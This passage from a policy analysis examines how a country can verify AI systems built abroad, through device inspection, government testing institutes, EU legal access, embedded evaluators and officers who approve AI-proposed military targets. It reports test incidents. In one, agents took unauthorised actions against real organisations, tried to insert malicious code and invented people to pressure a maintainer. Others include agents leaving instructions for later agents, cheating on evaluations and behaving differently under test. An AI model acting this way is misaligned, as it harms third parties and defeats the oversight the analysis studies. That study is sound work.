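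Random choice is the easiest protection to use because it requires no technical knowledge, but it does not make up for missing knowledge when engineers inspect the devices. If Norland rigged all ten devices and Sund's engineers had an independent 50 per cent chance of noticing the fault in each of the nine they dismantled, they would miss it in all nine only 0.2 per cent of the time. But if they had never heard of that kind of fault, they would miss it every time, however many devices they dismantled.

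Sund could gain some of the missing knowledge by joining the design work from the start, as Norway did with the information barrier. The British found that the Norwegians' fresh perspective challenged long-held British views. Sund could also hire experts from a third country, or share a permanent team with other states in its position. Few small countries could staff a centre like Britain's Huawei centre alone, since it needed about 40 specialists for one supplier and struggled to recruit them.

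AI systems could do part of this work by searching code and chip designs for flaws. But if Sund used Norland's model, it would be relying on the supplier it was trying to check. An open-weight model from another country, running on Sund's own computers, might find fewer flaws but would be more independent of Norland.

People inside the supplier can help even a verifier with little technical knowledge. Crypto AG's own engineers broke the HC-570, and customers might have learned of the weakness from them. Sund could offer rewards and a safe place to live to anyone who reported a violation. It would still need outside experts to judge whether a technical report was true.

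It could also insist that Norland explain the equipment. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement can treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. The NCSC did something similar when it limited its assurance because Huawei could not show how its products were built, although the NCSC had no evidence of sabotage. Sund's inspectors could apply such a rule without understanding the technology, because they would only need to record which requests Norland had failed to answer by the deadline. Sund's government would then have to be willing to declare a violation by the country that supplied its AI.

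## Testing AI models built in another country

A country that cannot inspect its supplier's chips or data centres can still test the AI model by setting it tasks and studying what it does. Britain set up an institute for this in 2023, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists similar institutes in Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore. The hope is that governments can find dangers early enough to have them fixed, or to keep the model out, before it does any harm. This can work only if the testers have enough access and the skill to use it, their results are correct, and their government can act on them.

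### What each level of access can show

An outside tester may get anything from an ordinary user's account to a desk in the developer's office.

| Access | What the tester can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | What users can get from the model with its safeguards on | What it could do without them |
| Queries with safeguards removed | That the model has a dangerous ability, if the tests bring it out | How the released version behaves |
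| Logs and training records | How the developer trained the model, and which failures it recorded | Whatever the developer did not record or hand over |
| Weights | How the model behaves in private tests, and something of how it works inside | How the developer uses and monitors it |
| Embedded staff | How the developer handles unreleased models, security and failures | What colleagues conceal |

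By querying a model, testers can show that it has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better test might reveal it. If the model runs on the supplier's computers, the supplier can read the questions. Norland would learn what Sund feared most, and could train its model to do well on those questions without making it safer in general.

If Sund had the weights, it could test the model in private. It would still have to confirm that its citizens were using the same weights, a problem much like the one the Huawei staff had with source code. Norland could also replace a hosted model overnight. Norland, for its part, would worry that the weights might leak. Embedded staff reduce that risk because they work on the developer's own machines. They can also learn things that no test of the model would reveal, such as whether anyone reads the alerts when the model misbehaves.

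### Britain's institute in 2026

Developers voluntarily let Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models, but access was patchy at first. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that in 2024 a committee of MPs found that some developers had not provided their models before release, despite an agreement at a summit the previous November. Access had improved by 2026. On 16 June that year, four days after the American order that cut off foreign users, a minister told the Lords that AISI had been one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before their release (House of Lords, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

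One of the institute's tests went wrong in late July, when it was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to measure hacking skill. It ran seven models on them as agents, working alone over many steps, with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

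A tester with an ordinary account could not have run this experiment, but the same unusual conditions make its results hard to interpret. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 per cent) went wrong in this way, compared with one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 per cent). These runs were not independent, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI concluded that the behaviour was possible, but could not say how likely it was in other settings or when the agent understood that its targets were real.

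On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to some American organisations. ITPro reports that the company had not given the model to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели* cites a Financial Times story that some British officials suspected Washington had asked for this. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of the risks of losing access to the newest models. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, and that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

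On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The US government's reason was that it wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. A senior official added that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before release only weeks earlier, so either American agencies had finished testing that model first or the policy was newer than the official suggested.

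A country can reasonably want to repair its own networks first, but that justifies a short delay at most. Anthropic and OpenAI had released several new models on 22 September, so an institute still waiting for them could no longer find problems before release. Britain also could not count on reading the American results. In June, White House officials had told the Commerce Department's testing unit to stop publishing its assessments while the government put a new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

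In a mild public reply, an AISI spokesperson said the institute would keep working closely with the United States and that AI risks "do not stop at national borders", according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

In October the White House restored Britain's access to new AI models for safety tests after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles III had helped bring ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).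 Britain is likely to remain reliant on other countries' technology. In July Narayan told MPs that the government was not trying to spend a huge amount of public money on a frontier language model, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026).

### The European Commission's legal right

Unlike Britain, which relies on an understanding, the European Union has a law that provides for testing AI models. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including frontier models. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model if the developer's documents don't show whether the developer is complying with the Act, or to investigate a serious risk across the EU.

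The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August. They let the Commission ask for:

- the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it;
- any access that the developer's own employees have.

The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the testers' activity, which would stop the developer from reading their questions. It can appoint outside experts, after considering their recent ties to the company. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. A developer that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

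By early December the Commission had used only the mildest of its powers. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's incidents, in which their models had hacked outside organisations during tests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the AI Office had decided the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. The Office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had since changed their risk assessments. Their replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

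On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far "only sent requests for information". ENISA had gained access to Mythos 5 through bargaining rather than under the Act.

The Commission's right may also begin too late, because some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would if a model escaped and affected the EU market. The Commission could argue for acting earlier, because other provisions require developers to assess and reduce risks that arise during development. But if the narrower reading is right,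 Europe's legal right does not cover models before release, unlike Britain's voluntary arrangement.

### When the supplier's government forbids access

Anthropic told the European Commission in 2026 that it needed the American government's permission to share Mythos, according to Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos*. If Washington had refused after August and Europe had demanded access, the company would have had to disobey one of them.

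Suppose a company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion faces that choice. Europe could fine it up to €1.5 billion, but its own government could prosecute its executives or shut down its data centres, so the company would probably refuse Europe and pay the fine. A European court could confirm that the company had broken EU law, but could not send officers into a data centre in California to collect the weights.

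The Commission could instead keep the model off the European market. This would give the company a strong reason to lobby its own government for permission, and an American government that wanted its companies to sell abroad might agree. The threat of a ban is weakest for the most closely guarded models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first, so there were no European sales to stop, and the Commission might have struggled to show that the Act applied. A European ban would also not stop someone elsewhere from using such a model against European networks.

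A legal right therefore helps most when the developer is reluctant and its government has no objection. It also spares the weaker partner from offering something in return each time a new model appears. But using it causes political friction. President Trump has accused the EU of targeting American companies with its technology laws.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Some private evaluators now have a continuing presence inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models. It compared them to examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

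OpenAI followed in November, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

In October, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign official who had read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much.

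METR's review could correct that impression, but a foreign government would still have to trust METR about the missing examples, and it has no right to tell METR what to investigate. Sund could instead ask to place its own officials inside the developer. However, the June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, so a similar order could remove Sund's officials when it most wanted them there. Evaluators from the supplier's own country would be more likely to keep their access, but their government might then forbid them to tell Sund what they found.

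### How quickly results go out of date

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and two models then substantially exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. At one doubling every 4.7 months, capabilities grow by more than half in three months. An institute that always received models three months late would be warning its government about capabilities well below those of the newest models.

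Even a single model can change within about a month. In May 2026, about a month after Mythos Preview launched, AISI tested a newer version of it. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version completed Cooling Tower, a simulated network that no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

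Rare failures are even harder to measure. If a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 tasks, a tester who sets it 1,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. In ordinary use, a million tasks a day would produce about 100 of them.

Some test results are hard to interpret. METR reported in June 2026 that it could not reliably measure one model's abilities because the model cheated on its tasks so often. Models may also behave differently during tests than in ordinary use.

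### Whether testing amounts to oversight

A government is most likely to withhold the models that worry it most, so the ones an ally gets to test may be the least alarming. De Zoete wrote that AISI's "trusted relationships" let it test a range of models that represented industry-wide jumps in capability. Those tests are valuable for following the general trend, but less useful if the danger lies in the one model AISI has not seen.

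Britain's record on competence is mixed. AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind, with a budget of about £66 million a year, and it stopped the July tests within an hour of its security alert. But the agents' unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, and nobody noticed until the 28th because the institute had no monitoring designed to watch those tests live. It has since promised tighter control of internet access and real-time monitoring. Smaller countries would find this work harder, though they can learn a good deal from the mistakes AISI publishes.

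Testers also need to be free to report bad news. An institute that depends on developers' goodwill might soften its findings to keep its access. AISI published its report on Mythos 5 in August and did not receive Mythos 5.1 in September. The American request is a better explanation for this than punishment for the report, since Anthropic had given the new model to nobody outside the United States. Even so, an institute in this position would have reason to worry about offending a developer.

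Personal ties can create similar doubts. In September Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, questioned how Matt Clifford could remain chair of the research agency ARIA while taking a lobbying job at Anthropic, as the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) shows. She also asked how ARIA, which funds AI research but does not run AISI's tests, would protect commercially valuable information.

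The weakest premise for Britain is that it has the power to act. AISI could publish its findings on Mythos 5, warn the people affected and ask Anthropic for changes, but it had no authority to keep the model from other users. In the same letter, Onwurah asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough. The European Commission can order a model off the market, but had not done so by December.

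A country can act on some test results without anyone's permission. Narayan said in October that two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in British systems. Britain could fix those itself, even if it had no influence over the model's developer. Testing therefore improves a country's defences more than its control over the supplier.

### Approving targets that another state's AI proposes

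In a military coalition, an ally may have the power to act on each output of a partner's AI system. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) describes the American war with Iran that began in February 2026 as the first in which the US military used frontier AI on such a scale. Suppose Norland and Sund fight an air campaign together. Norland's AI system searches drone and satellite pictures and proposes targets, and a Sund officer must approve each target before Sund's aircraft attack it.

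Whether this approval is an effective safeguard may depend on the number of proposals. Suppose the system proposes 200 targets a day, 10 of them wrong, and Sund has four officers who each work eight hours. Suppose also that a proper check takes 15 minutes, catches 70 per cent of the wrong targets and never rejects a sound one. The officers can then properly check 128 of the 200 proposals each day.

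| Rule | Wrong targets approved per day | Sound targets lost per day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything on the system's summary | 10 | 0 |
| Check 128 and approve the rest | About 5.5 | 0 |
| Check 128 and refuse the rest | About 2 | About 68 |
| Add three officers and check all 200 | 3 | 0 |

Sund should therefore insist that silence counts as refusal. Norland would then have a reason to send fewer proposals or help pay for more officers. If silence counted as approval, Norland could overwhelm the officers by speeding up the system.

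Each proposal should come with records that let the officer reach a separate judgement:

- the original pictures or intercepted messages, and when Norland collected them;
- what commanders had told the system to look for, and any civilians or protected buildings it had detected nearby;
- which version of the model produced the proposal, and what had changed since Sund last tested it.

If Norland chose all the evidence, the officer would be close to holding an uninformed veto, so Sund would also need some pictures from its own drones. Gupta points out that a state using a foreign system may be unable to know what its makers designed it to prioritise or refuse. Gupta recommends contracts that require suppliers to disclose the sources of their training data and any change in what the model can do, and that forbid them to withdraw service during a conflict.

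Before the campaign, Sund should test the system on past cases whose answers Sund knows but Norland has not seen. It has to test the military version, because good results from a public model might not carry over. Gupta cites reports that Anthropic's guidelines for classified military use will differ from those for its standard products.

The tests should continue during the campaign, because Norland could quietly reduce the system's accuracy or substitute an older model. A system that was right 95 per cent of the time would average 475 correct answers on 500 fresh cases of similar difficulty, and its score would typically vary by about five. If its accuracy fell to 90 per cent, the average would drop to 450, and Sund would almost certainly notice.

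The officer also needs to be able to refuse a target without proving that it is wrong and without harming their career. Sund's commanders should be able to suspend the whole system if Norland changes the model without telling them. As with a red card, Norland could still send its own aircraft after a refusal. To prevent that, Sund would need a broader agreement, for instance that nobody may attack a refused target from Sund's bases or with Sund's intelligence. It would have to negotiate this with Norland directly, since international rules offer little help. In February 2026, 35 states endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI, but neither the United States nor China signed.

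Sund can also check whether its officers are still doing their job. If 10 of each day's 200 proposals are wrong and seven officers catch 70 per cent of the errors, they should refuse about seven proposals a day. If a week passes without a refusal, the officers have probably stopped checking the proposals, though the system may have improved.
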